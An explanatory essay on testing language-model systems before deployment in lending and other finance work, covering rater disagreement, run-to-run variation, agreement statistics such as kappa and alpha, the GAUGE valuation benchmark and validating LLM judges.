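# Evaluating language models before deployment when raters disagree, outputs vary and decisions must be explained

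## What an evaluation before deployment has to settle

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that an organisation runs on an AI system to gather evidence for deciding whether to let it do real work. In finance, many of the systems now being tested are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can read documents, answer questions and write in ordinary language. A bank may want one to read loan files, an insurer to sort claims, or an adviser to draft recommendations.

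In the usual test, the tester collects questions with known answers, puts each one to the system once, and reports the share it got right. This works well for arithmetic, but badly when qualified people disagree about the right answer, when the system can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, or when the firm has to explain its decision to somebody. Decisions about money often have all three features.

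### A lending assistant

A hypothetical lender makes unsecured consumer loans in the United States. It wants to use an assistant, built from a language model and other software, to read each application along with the credit report, tax returns and bank statements. The assistant recommends approve, refer or decline, where "refer" sends the file to a credit officer for a full review. When it recommends a decline, it also drafts the reasons the lender will give the applicant. A credit officer signs off on every decline.

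One loan application serves as the main example. A self-employed electrician asks to borrow $18,000 over five years. The new loan would cost her about $400 a month, on top of the $1,250 she already pays each month on other debts. Her tax returns show an income of $61,000 in 2024 and $44,000 in 2025, and she explains in a letter that a shoulder injury kept her off work for part of the second year. Under the lender's policy, total debt payments should not exceed 40% of gross monthly income. For self-employed applicants, the policy requires staff to use "a reasonable estimate of continuing income" but gives no further guidance.

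Averaging the two years gives a monthly income of $4,375, and her debt payments are 37.7% of that, which is within the limit. Using 2025 alone gives $3,667 a month and a ratio of 45%, well over the limit. The decision depends on which income figure is used, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them.

### Approving a system and ranking models

Before the lender deploys the assistant, it has to decide whether this system may do this task, under these controls, for these people. Changing the system, the task, the controls or the people can change the answer.

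The system includes the model, the instructions that the lender wrote, the software that turns scanned pages into text, and the version of the credit policy that the assistant consults. If the software misreads a tax return, even a model that reasons correctly will use the wrong income. The task matters because the stakes are lower when the assistant recommends than when it decides, and lower for a $2,000 loan than for an $18,000 one. Controls are anything that can stop an error from reaching a customer. Here an officer signs off declines, but nobody signs off approvals, so a mistaken approval goes straight through. The people are the lender's own applicants, and a test that covers only salaried employees with one payslip each leaves out files like the electrician's.

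A benchmark serves a different purpose, which is mainly to rank models on the same fixed set of test questions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates this model-level evaluation from product-level evaluation, which covers the complete system and its setting. It defines evaluation as assessing whether a system is fit for what its product is meant to achieve. Similarly, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a four-stage method for building each assessment from an organisation's own objectives.

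Benchmarks are cheap to run and their results can be compared across models, so they can help a lender short of time or expertise draw up a shortlist. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model near the top of a public leaderboard may still fail once a firm has added its own data, safeguards and document search.

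Approving a model, unlike ranking several, also requires a pass mark. A model can rank first of five even if none of them is good enough. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish the quality a team cares about, how the team measures it, and the criterion, which is the level that counts as acceptable. For the lender, the quality might be sound recommendations, the measurement might be agreement with its credit officers, and the criterion might be agreement on 95% of files. The 95% is a judgment about how much error the lender will tolerate and who will bear it, and it can't be derived from the measurement.

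The controls also affect that judgment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but still fall well short of what it would need to act alone. The same assistant, with the same test results, could therefore be acceptable as an aid to credit officers but not as their replacement.

### How a language model produces an answer

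A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. This random draw is called sampling. The model then computes new scores from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

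A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose the assistant has reached the point of writing its recommendation on the electrician, and only three words are in contention: "approve" with a score of 2.0, "refer" with 1.5 and "decline" with 0. The probabilities then work out as follows.

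| Temperature | Approve | Refer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring token every time. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero for reasons outside sampling, such as the way a provider batches requests. A low temperature makes the leading answer come up more often, however narrow its lead, but does not make that answer any more correct.

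The table also simplifies by leaving out the summary of the file that the assistant writes before its recommendation. Every token of that summary becomes input for the text that follows. If one summary happens to contain "average income over two years" and another "current income", the two recommendations start from different texts. Even a small difference of this kind can lead to a different decision.

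### The vocabulary of a test

A *case* is one input the tester gives the system, such as the electrician's application with all its documents. A *run* is one execution of the system on one case, so ten runs on her application produce ten recommendations, which may differ. The International Network's guidance uses "test item" for a case and "trial" for a run. Confusingly, it also uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations.

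A *rater* is a person who scores an output or decides a case for comparison. Raters include a compliance specialist who scores the drafted letter and a credit officer who decides the electrician's case without seeing the assistant's recommendation.

The *reference* is whatever the tester compares the output with. It can be an answer key, but it can also take other forms. For the electrician's income, it could be a range, such as $44,000 to $52,500. For the recommendation, it could be a distribution (six officers in ten would approve) or the individual decisions of a panel's members.

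An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's outputs. The lender might use one to check whether each of several thousand drafted letters gives a specific reason, a job that would take its staff weeks. The same doubts apply to the judge as to the system under test, so the International Network tells evaluators to check a representative sample of the judge's scores against human judgments.

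### Three assumptions inside one accuracy score

With these terms, the usual accuracy score for *n* cases is

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*y*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ]

where *y*ᵢ is the system's output on case *i*, *r*ᵢ is the reference, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The notation carries three assumptions. There is a single *r*ᵢ, so each case has one right answer. There is a single *y*ᵢ, so one run represents the system. And the bracket compares answers and nothing else, so a correct output needs no reasons. The electrician's application can break each of them.

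Suppose three credit officers review a loan application from a woman whose income fell after an injury. The first treats the injury as a one-off, averages her income over two years and approves the loan. The second lends only against what she earns now, and declines. The third refers the file, wanting to see this year's bank deposits before deciding. All three decisions follow the policy. An assistant that approves the loan would gain a point if the first officer wrote the answer key but lose one if the second did, so its score can change even when the assistant has not.

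The lender could have the officers vote, or talk until they agree. Either method produces an answer key, but the key doesn't record that the case was contested. Declining the electrician then counts as the same error as declining an applicant whom every officer would have approved. *Rating indeterminacy* means that more than one rating of the same output is defensible. The term doesn't cover disagreements caused by mistakes, such as an officer overlooking the second tax return, which can be resolved by correcting the mistake.

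Suppose the reference stays fixed at "approve" and the lender runs the assistant twice. The first run averages the income and approves, while the second uses the latest year and declines. This is a *decision flip*, a different decision on the same case in another run, and the Princeton researchers report that AI agents often behave inconsistently in this way. A test with one run per case records only one of the possible decisions. Over many cases the random variation partly evens out, so the overall average may be close to the truth, but the lender cannot learn which applicants would get a different decision in another run.

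Whether an assistant fails on the same files each time affects what the lender can do about it. Two assistants could both be right on 90% of files. One always fails on the same tenth, all self-employed applicants with falling incomes. The lender can largely contain this problem by sending every self-employed applicant to a credit officer. The other fails on a different tenth each time, so the lender has no similar rule, because nothing in a file shows in advance that the assistant will get it wrong. The Princeton researchers argue that, for AI agents in general, consistent failures allow a targeted fix, and that a standard accuracy figure cannot distinguish them from failures that change from run to run.

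The last assumption can fail even when the answer is right. Suppose the reference is "decline", because the lender's senior officer relies on the latest year. The assistant also declines, so its answer is marked correct. But it used the two-year average, which should have led to an approval. It declined only because it counted a $310 car payment twice, once from the credit report and once from the bank statements, which pushed the ratio over the limit, to 44.8%. The letter it then drafted gives a short credit history as the reason. The applicant's history is short, so the letter is plausible, but that had nothing to do with how the assistant reached its recommendation.

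The electrician now waits for her credit history to lengthen and never hears of an error she could have cleared up with one phone call. The lender has a fault that will surface again with the next car loan, quite possibly on a file that every officer would approve. US creditors must also give specific and accurate reasons when they turn an applicant down, as the law firm Venable (2026) notes. They do so in an *adverse action notice*, and the assistant's letter is a draft of one.

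### Why decisions about money strain all three

The electrician is a made-up example, but banks already use AI for the step that decides her case. In May 2026 the Canadian bank TD (2026) announced a set of AI agents for mortgages and home equity credit lines. They classify the client's documents, extract the key figures, calculate income, check the figures against parts of the bank's policy, look for discrepancies and write a summary memo for the underwriter. TD said this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours.

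TD describes a system that writes a memo rather than a recommendation, so it does less than the invented assistant. Still, an underwriter who reads an income of $44,000 in the memo is already close to a decision. TD also reported more accurate results without saying what reference it used to measure accuracy. The reference is obvious for a figure copied from a payslip, but the correct continuing income of a self-employed person is itself in dispute.

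Banks are also letting AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Old rules can be a problem because they may leave decisions to "reasonable" judgment and assume that a trained person will supply it and can answer for it afterwards.

In insurance, much of the evidence arrives as free text. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, built a demonstration on synthetic workers' compensation claims. A language model read each description and extracted the main injured body part, the number of body parts injured and the cause. A second model then used this information to predict the cost of the claim. The categories for cause include both lifting and falling, so a claim from a worker who slips while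 carrying a box could reasonably go under either.

To check the extraction, the two authors labelled 100 claims together and agreed on one label for each. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and it leaves no record of how often they would have disagreed working separately. They also stored the model's raw outputs, because those can vary from run to run even at temperature zero. This makes the published analysis repeatable, but the result for a new claim still depends on a single run.

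The same problem arises in property valuation, where the disagreement is over a number. Two competent valuers can put a house at $400,000 and $385,000, and both can defend their figures. For a loan of $312,000, the loan-to-value ratio is 78% at the first value and 81% at the second. If the lender's limit is 80%, a difference well within normal professional judgment decides whether the buyer gets the house. A language model whose valuation varies between the two figures from run to run has the same effect, and there is no professional to ask why. In financial advice the disagreement starts even earlier, over how much risk a client can bear, and a client who is given only the name of a fund cannot judge whether to follow the advice.

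Fixing one of these problems can hide or complicate another. Suppose the lender deals with disagreement by accepting any recommendation that at least one qualified officer would defend. Both approving and declining the electrician then pass the test, and the lender never finds out that her loan depends on a random draw. Or suppose the lender deals with variation by running every file five times and taking the majority recommendation. If three runs decline her, the lender has to explain all three in its letter, and two may have relied on her latest year's income while the other counted her car payment twice.

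## When qualified people disagree about the right answer

Managers in finance tend to underestimate how much their staff disagree. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes an exercise at two financial firms, where about 70 professionals in one and 50 in the other put dollar amounts on the same few case files without knowing that the study was about consistency. The researchers divided the gap between each pair's amounts by the pair's average, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% and 60%. People with five or more years in the job did no better. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that at an insurer the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters handling identical claims.

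Asking several people makes the assistant's score depend less on who wrote the answer key. When they disagree, the lender also needs to find out why, because only some disagreements require a correction.

### Four sources of disagreement

The electrician's file can produce all four. Her existing debts cost $1,250 a month, the new loan would add $400, and the lender's limit is 40% of gross income.

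Suppose one officer forgets to add the $400. The ratio drops to 34% even on her weaker 2025 income, so he approves. This is a slip, and he would correct it as soon as a colleague pointed it out. Training and checklists reduce slips but can't eliminate them, because people get tired and busy. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) found that relying on impressions and explanations that are hard to put into numbers led to worse loans at a large US credit union when the loan officers were busy.

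Two careful officers can disagree because an instruction is unclear. Suppose $200 of the $1,250 goes toward a loan that the electrician co-signed for her brother, who pays her back each month. The policy limits "total debt payments" and doesn't mention co-signed loans. On her 2025 income, an officer who counts the $200 gets 45% and declines, while one who leaves it out gets 39.5% and approves. The lender can resolve this disagreement by stating in the policy whether co-signed loans count and training staff to follow it.

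Sometimes the file lacks the fact that would settle the matter. An officer may want to see this year's bank deposits. Most of the officer's colleagues would approve the loan if the deposits showed that the electrician was back at full-time work, and most would decline it if they didn't. More training would not give the officers this information. Limited information also affects some applicants more than others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimated that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others. A lender that drops every contested file from its test may therefore drop more files from some groups than from others.

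The remaining disagreements are real differences of judgment. Two officers can have every document, read the policy the same way, make no mistakes and still disagree. One may expect a shoulder injury to recur in a physical trade, while the other thinks one bad year means little. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found this kind of disagreement among US bank examiners, who rate a bank on six components, such as capital and earnings, and then give it an overall rating. Examiners weighted the components differently, so they could agree on all six and still reach different overall ratings.

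Training removes a difference of judgment only if it tells people which judgment to make. The lender can do that with a rule, such as "always average two years". The electrician's case then has a right answer, because the lender has chosen one. But a rule can be less accurate than the judgment it replaces. In the bank examiners' case, a simple formula predicted banks' later problems less accurately than the examiners did, although moderate limits on the examiners' discretion made their ratings more informative and less noisy.

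Kahneman was less tolerant of this kind of disagreement. According to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, he thought an insurer should speak with "one voice", so that two underwriters with the same information set similar premiums. He has a point, since the electrician's loan shouldn't depend on which officer opens her file. But that is a reason for the lender to choose a rule. If a tester treats one officer's answer as the truth before the lender has chosen, the tester is setting the lender's policy.

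### Separating variation from error

Statisticians have modelled rater error since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each item's hidden true label and each rater's reliability. The method assumes that every item has a true label, but language researchers kept finding items that didn't seem to have one. Plank (2022) brought their work together in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. One 2019 study had found plausible variation in at least a fifth of its data. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences and kept "error" for things like lapses of attention, though telling the two apart remained an open problem.

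In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to judge whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The raters could choose more than one label and had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They did not endorse about 11% of their own earlier answers. Removing those answers raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even then, each pair had an average of 1.5 labels that at least one rater still stood by.

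The raters had made many errors, but correcting them didn't produce one agreed answer for every item. How much of the disagreement came from error is less certain, because reading other people's reasons may have changed some raters' minds as well as exposed their mistakes. The researchers also picked items that earlier raters had disagreed about. A lender could copy the procedure with little extra work by having officers write one line of reasoning per decision, then review the anonymized decisions and reasons a month later.

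Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that most tests force raters to pick one option even when they find several reasonable, which distorts the record of their views. Suppose three of ten officers would only approve the electrician, two would only decline her, and five could defend either decision. If four of those five tick "approve", the approval rate is 70%. If only one does, it is 40%, even though the officers' views are the same. The simple remedy is to ask each officer to tick every decision he or she could defend.

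*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the sentence data with a statistical model that separates ambiguous items, raters' stable habits, momentary lapses and real differences of interpretation. The result depended on what counted as an error. When it meant departing from the consensus, items varied more than raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier label, raters varied far more than items (1.19 and 0.05).

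The same researchers propose testing whether a task has a single right answer by having raters judge each other's answers. It may still have one if the variation comes from items that confuse everyone, but probably doesn't if certain raters keep accepting each other's answers and rejecting everyone else's. A lender that finds this second pattern among its officers has two schools of thought, and more training on the existing policy is unlikely to bring them into agreement.

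### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Before looking for causes, a lender needs to know how much its officers disagree, and the share of files on which they match can mislead. Two underwriters who each approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the two underwriters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same approval rate but ignored the files. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For example, two batches of 100 files could each have 16 disagreements, split evenly between the two underwriters.

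| | Both approve | Both decline | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 80 | 4 | 16 | 84% | 79% | 0.24 |
| Batch B | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

In batch A each underwriter approves 88 files, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, because the underwriters both declined only four of the 20 files that at least one of them declined. In batch B, they both declined 42 of 58 such files.

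Still, kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases and on how one defines chance agreement. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a second coefficient, Gwet's AC1, beside kappa because its verdicts were lopsided and the two coefficients handle chance differently. For the underwriters, AC1 is 0.80 in batch A and 0.68 in batch B, the reverse of kappa's ranking. A lender should therefore publish the counts along with any coefficient.

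Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and lets the tester treat some disagreements as worse than others:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Suppose two officers agree on 84 files (60 approvals, 12 referrals and 12 declines) and split on 16. If every disagreement counts the same, alpha is 0.67 whether all 16 splits are between approve and refer or all are between approve and decline. If approve, refer and decline are instead scored 1, 2 and 3, and distance is the squared difference between scores, alpha is 0.84 when the splits are between approve and refer, but 0.51 when they are between approve and decline.

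This is also why two coefficients computed from the same scores can differ. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored how well the source documents supported a student policy assistant's answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Alpha was 0.89. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several raters but counts near misses as full disagreements, was 0.85.

Low values are common outside finance too. When five people labelled each response in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), average kappa was 0.33 and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Neither coefficient shows why the raters disagreed. Kappa would be the same whether the 16 split files came from slips or from defensible differences in judgment.

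### Grading professionals against each other

The most direct evidence from finance comes from company valuation. An analyst estimates a company's value per share by forecasting its future cash flows and discounting them at a rate that reflects their risk. For *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected spreadsheets that professional analysts had built for commercial work, including 137 that covered 65 companies, with two or three for each. They treated one analyst's spreadsheet as the answer key and graded another's against it, then swapped the roles. The score was the share of up to nine quantities that matched within a set tolerance, such as 5% for revenue, 10% for the share price and half a percentage point for the discount rate.

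Across 108 such comparisons, the median score was 0.33, and more than nine in ten scores were below 0.70. Even with every tolerance four times as wide, a third were still below that level. Agreement varied a lot from one quantity to another.

| Quantity | Comparisons | Match at standard tolerance | Match at triple tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate (return on safe government debt) | 82 | 66% | 90% |
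| Next year's revenue | 43 | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium (extra return expected from shares) | 86 | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 100 | 32% | 66% |
| Beta (how strongly the share moves with the market) | 96 | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal growth (growth after the forecast ends) | 30 | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | 34 | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate | 122 | 13% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues see a gradient in these figures, from quantities an analyst can look up to quantities that need judgment. That is broadly right, but the exact order depends on the tolerances. When the tolerances are tripled, the discount rate is no longer last.

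Two analysts' discount rates for the same company typically differed by 1.47 percentage points. With that difference, a cash flow that starts at $100 and grows at 2.5% a year forever would be worth about $1,540 at a 9% discount rate but about $1,250 at 10.47%. The analysts' values per share typically differed by 25%. In 14 comparisons that used the same year's accounts, the two values were never within 10% of each other.

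These findings don't prove that every difference was defensible. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the spreadsheets also differed in date, purpose and quality, so the differences reflect slips and missing information as well as judgment. The sample is also small, because the audit counts each pairing twice, once in each direction.

### "It differs from the expert's answer, so it is wrong"

This inference needs three premises: the case has one right answer, the expert gave it, and the gap is large enough to matter.

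The first premise holds for only part of the electrician's file. Her 2025 income comes to $3,667 a month, so an assistant that writes $3,867 has made a mistake. But the policy permits several estimates of her continuing income, so the premise fails there.

The second premise can fail even when there is one right answer, because experts make mistakes. The raters who later rejected 11% of their own labels would have made an unreliable answer key. Experts' records can also be incomplete. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compared the reasons that several small language models gave for denying real mortgage applications with the codes the lender had recorded. The average overlap, measured as shared reasons divided by all the reasons either side gave, was 0.21 to 0.40. The models may well have given bad reasons, but nobody can tell how much overlap to expect without a second underwriter's codes.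 The lender's codes are more useful for comparing two versions of the same application. The study also changed the neighbourhood in each application and scored both versions against the same codes, so flaws in the codes affected both scores.

Debt ratios of 37.7% and 38.1% lead to the same decision, but ratios of 39.9% and 40.1% lead to different ones. A fixed tolerance can't capture whether a difference changes the outcome for the customer, which is what matters.

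An answer that differs from the expert's is still evidence of error, and that evidence is stronger when other experts agree more often. Professionals agreed on the risk-free rate about two times in three, so an unusual figure there is suspect. They agreed on the discount rate only about one time in eight, so an unusual discount rate is very weak evidence of error.

### Choosing what to compare with

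A lender can use several kinds of reference in the same test, choosing one for each part of the output.

| Reference | Example from the electrician's file | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2025 income is $3,667 a month | Arithmetic, copied figures, questions that a written rule settles | Marks defensible alternatives as errors |
| Range | Continuing income is $44,000 to $52,500 | A number that calls for judgment | Treats every value inside it as equally good |
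| Distribution | Six officers in ten approve, three refer, one declines | Checking whether the assistant recognises a contested case | Needs many raters and loses their reasons |
| Panel | Three officers' separate decisions, with reasons | Costly decisions and competing schools of thought | Expensive, and a small panel can miss a view |

One measure that Plank lists for scoring against a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the share of officers choosing each decision and *q* is the probability the assistant gives it. If the officers split 60/30/10 between approve, refer and decline, and the assistant reports 90/5/5, the divergence is 0.36. An exact match would score 0, and an assistant that gave zero probability to a decision some officer made would score infinity.

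This measure suits the confidence an assistant reports but is a poor target for its decisions. An assistant that approved the electrician on six runs in ten, referred her on three and declined her on one would match the officers' split exactly, but her loan would depend on chance. When officers split like this, the lender will usually want the assistant to refer the file every time.

With a panel, the lender can check whether the assistant agrees with the officers about as often as they agree with each other. If the officers agree with each other on 84% of files and the assistant agrees with them on 82%, it disagrees about as often as a colleague would. An assistant that agrees with them on only 60% needs a closer look.

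Another option takes little extra work and needs no new kind of reference. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates models separately on the items where people agree and the items where they don't. A lender that did this could hold the assistant to a strict standard on the files every officer would approve, without the contested files affecting that result.

### Practice ranges and gates

Lu and colleagues used their audit to build GAUGE, a benchmark of 196 tasks that each require a complete valuation, consisting of a spreadsheet, a short memo and a file of sourced assumptions. The benchmark draws on 1,001 professional spreadsheets covering 922 companies. Code performs 29 of its 56 checks, a language model scores 23 against written criteria, and numerical rules decide the other four. Each check is worth 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work, but checks done by code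 are worth at most 60.

For some quantities that need judgment, GAUGE uses a *practice range*, the span of values that professionals use. To earn full marks, a discount rate must be within 3.74 percentage points of the rate used by an analyst who valued the same company, and within the middle 80% of rates across that industry. In 90% of same-company pairs, the rates differed by no more than 3.74 points.

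Suppose the analyst used 9.0%, which gives a range of 5.26% to 12.74%, and the industry range is 7.5% to 11.5%. The practice range is then also 7.5% to 11.5%. GAUGE gives partial credit to answers that fall outside the practice range by up to half its width, which extends the limits to 5.5% and 13.5%. An agent that chose 10% would get full marks, one that chose 13% would get 60 points, and one that chose 14% would get no points.

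Despite the paper's title, GAUGE still relies partly on a single analyst. The discount-rate range is centred on one analyst's figure, and the check on forecast profit margins measures the distance from one analyst's hidden number. Only two of the 56 checks use practice ranges.

A high average can hide a serious error. One agent's spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years, which makes a valuation unusable. GAUGE therefore has eight *gates*, which are failures that cap the score regardless of the average.

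| Failure | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| The forecast uses later information than it should | 35 |
| The balance sheet doesn't balance | 40 |
| The cash flow statement doesn't match the cash balance | 45 |
| Too many forecast cells hold typed numbers instead of formulas | 50 |
| A cited source cell is missing or empty | 50 |
| Business segments don't add up to the company total | 55 |
| A circular calculation has no solution | 60 |
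| The step from company value to share value is missing or wrong | 60 |

If an attempt triggers several gates, the lowest cap applies. The unbalanced spreadsheet got 40 instead of 60. When the researchers removed the gates and re-ranked the agents, 11 of 276 pairs changed order, and in ten of those the agent with more of these failures moved ahead.

A gate also makes false alarms more harmful. The first version of the citation gate flagged 77% of attempts because it required every number in the memo, even harmless rounded figures, to appear in the assumptions file. Lu and colleagues narrowed it and rescored everything. Some real brokers' spreadsheets also triggered gates because of their layout. A lender that made "counts the same debt twice" a gate would first need to test it on files that its best officers had handled correctly.

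### How people and agents scored

To see whether GAUGE measures skill, the researchers gave 55 people three tasks each, with the same inputs and scoring as the agents. They also ran each of 24 agents once on a fixed set of 48 tasks. The table separates mechanical construction, such as making the statements tie together, from judgment, such as choosing assumptions that suit the company.

| | Overall score | Construction checks passed | Judgment checks passed |
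|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 93% | 89% |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 86% | 59% |
| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 66% | 45% |
| Best agent (Claude Fable 5) | 53.4 | 93% | 78% |

The three groups of people ranked in the expected order, and the weakest senior analyst beat the strongest junior. All 24 agents, the models available in July 2026, did better at construction than at judgment, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. For senior analysts the gap was under four points, so the judgment checks aren't simply harder for everyone. The agents were particularly weak at adapting a standard method to a specific company. They defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases but tested the valuation against the company's real operating drivers in only 9%.

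The overall scores are harder to interpret. Under the published rule, a flawless spreadsheet would score about 79 when every check applies, because the code checks are capped at 60 points. But the senior analysts average 88.3, with 17% of their attempts triggering a gate. Either Lu and colleagues applied a different rule from the one they describe, or the human scores are on another scale. They conclude that the best agent scores below 15 of the 18 junior analysts, but it passed more checks of both kinds than the juniors did on average. The gap between construction and judgment is a safer finding than this ranking because it is based on the pass rates.

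### Objections to practice ranges

A range built from what professionals do will include whatever they all get wrong. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) found in experiments that commercial loan officers rated loans as significantly less risky when their pay scheme was more permissive. If a lender paid its officers for volume and built a range from their decisions, the range would lean towards approval, and the officers would agree closely with one another. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people can detect scatter without knowing the right answer, but need that answer to detect a shared bias. A lender may wait years to learn how a loan turned out, and it almost never learns about the applicants it declined.

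Lu and colleagues accept that being within the range is "weaker than being correct". Checking against the range can still catch values that hardly any professional would use. To catch a mistake that the professionals share, the lender needs evidence from outside the group, such as repayment records or officers who work under different incentives.

Ranges may also reward convention, since an agent with a good reason for an unusual discount rate loses points while one that repeats the industry average gains them. GAUGE's experiments support this worry. Giving agents a table of typical industry assumptions raised their valuation score by 4.0 points, although the table told them nothing about the company. Training a model on 146 successful attempts raised its valuation score by 8.4 points but lowered its score for assumptions by 4.9, and its overall score barely changed. Separately checking how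 the agent reached its figure helps, and a lender can review values outside the range instead of failing them automatically.

A range wide enough to include most professionals' values might also include almost any value. Lu and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the industry ranges without a given company and checking whether they contained the values that professionals had used for it. About 81% fell inside. They then shifted those values by one, two and three times the typical disagreement between analysts, and the ranges excluded 37%, 66% and 85% of them, respectively. For the discount rate, the largest of these shifts is 4.4 percentage points, and about a fifth of the values shifted that far still fell inside the range.

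Narrower ranges exclude more bad values but also more good ones. At the narrowest setting tested, the ranges excluded 90% of the values that the researchers had shifted by two units, but contained only 56% of the real values. The wider range that earned partial credit for share prices excluded none of the values shifted down by two units. Since all the real values came from the same pool of analysts, these tests can't detect a mistake that the whole pool shares.

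For a lending decision, where the range falls can matter more than how wide it is. The electrician's payments would total $1,650 a month, which is 40% of an annual income of $49,500. That figure is within her income range of $44,000 to $52,500, so two estimates can both pass the test and lead to opposite decisions. The lender can check whether the range crosses the cut-off and, when it does, count only "refer" as correct.

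## Using a language model as the grader when people disagree

Scoring written outputs by hand is slow. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 hours of work to label the comments that five language models wrote on 366 student programs. A lender that revises its assistant every few weeks would need a similar amount of work each time, so using an LLM judge is an obvious way to save time.

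To check a model judge against people, testers usually ask several people to rate the same outputs and pool their ratings into one label per output, such as the median. The judge passes if it agrees closely enough with those labels. But pooling assumes that each output has one correct rating. When raters have real differences of judgment, the test can lead testers to choose the wrong judge, and it can make an ordinary judge look better than a person.

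### How forced choice selects the wrong judge

Suppose the lender's staff read 100 drafted letters and judge whether each one gives a specific reason. Everyone would say yes to 40 letters and no to 20. The other 40 use wording like "income insufficient for amount requested", and the staff could defend either answer. The form allows only one answer, so to be cautious they answer no to all 40. The lender then tries two judges.

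| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clear letters | 60 right | 50 right |
| 40 doubtful letters | Answers yes | Answers no |
| Agreement with the staff's forced answers | 60% | 90% |
| Answers the staff could defend | 100% | 90% |

Judge B ranks above judge A on the usual test, even though B makes ten real mistakes and A makes none. B ranks higher only because it resolves doubtful letters the same way as the staff. If the lender wants doubtful letters to fail, it should say so in the instructions, which either judge could follow.

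In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they could defend, and test how much this affects the choice of judge. They used nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as fluency and factual consistency. For each measure of agreement with the raters, they picked the model that scored best, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had a given property. In the published version, judges picked with the standard measures performed up to 31% worse than those picked with the fuller ratings. An early draft reported 34%, from a single dataset.

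The fuller measure compares the share of staff who would accept each answer with the share of the judge's runs that accept it. Suppose 90% of staff would accept "yes" for a letter and 60% would accept "no", while the judge accepts "yes" on 80% of its runs and "no" on 70%. The squared error for that letter is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the tester averages this error over all the letters.

The 31% figure comes partly from simulation. The datasets held only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume which other answers the human raters would have accepted. They based the range of assumptions on the models' behaviour, which varied widely. On one fluency task, models that picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. The loss in a lending test could be larger or smaller.

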